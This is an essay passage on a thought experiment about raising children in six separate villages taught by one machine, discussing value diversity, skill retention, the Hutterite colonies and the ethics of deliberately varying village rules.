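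Raising the children in separate villages would produce a variety of values that people actually lived by. Suppose there were six villages of fifty children, each with different rules about property, quarrels and work. People could visit, marry and move between them. If one village's rules failed, its people could learn from the other five. If people kept moving to one village, its rules would probably be working well, though the reason might just be better soil.

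Small villages are worse at keeping skills. By Henrich's formula, fifty learners can maintain only skills with a ratio of α to β below about 4.5, compared with 6.3 for three hundred. The villages would have to share their crafts freely while keeping their customs somewhat apart, but visitors who came to learn about nets would also see how their hosts ran a court. Zhong's simulations suggest that differences disappear quickly when even a modest share of contact is with outsiders.

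The Hutterites, a Protestant group who own their goods in common, have kept a balance of this kind for a long time. About 440 lived in communal colonies in North America in 1880. By 1950 there were about 8,500 Hutterites, according to the demographers Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer. There are now tens of thousands. When a colony grows to around 150 people, it buys land and splits in two. The colonies share a faith and visit one another, but they belong to branches that differ over things like dress and technology. However, the Hutterites are an example chosen in hindsight because they survived, and they can buy tractors and use hospitals in the country around them.

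Six villages taught by one machine might differ less than they appeared to. If the machine had a mistaken idea about how to treat people who cannot work, for example, all six would probably learn it. Zhong and colleagues recommend training several different models, though Jiang's results suggest that even different models might give similar answers. The children would add some differences, which could grow after handover.

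Planning the differences also raises a moral problem. To learn anything from six sets of rules, the designers would have to expect some to be worse than others, yet still raise fifty children under each. They could limit the harm by giving every village the same few protections, such as a ban on violence and the right to move elsewhere, and by varying only customs that decent societies have disagreed about. The right to leave would need the most careful enforcement, because a village losing people would have the strongest reason to stop them.
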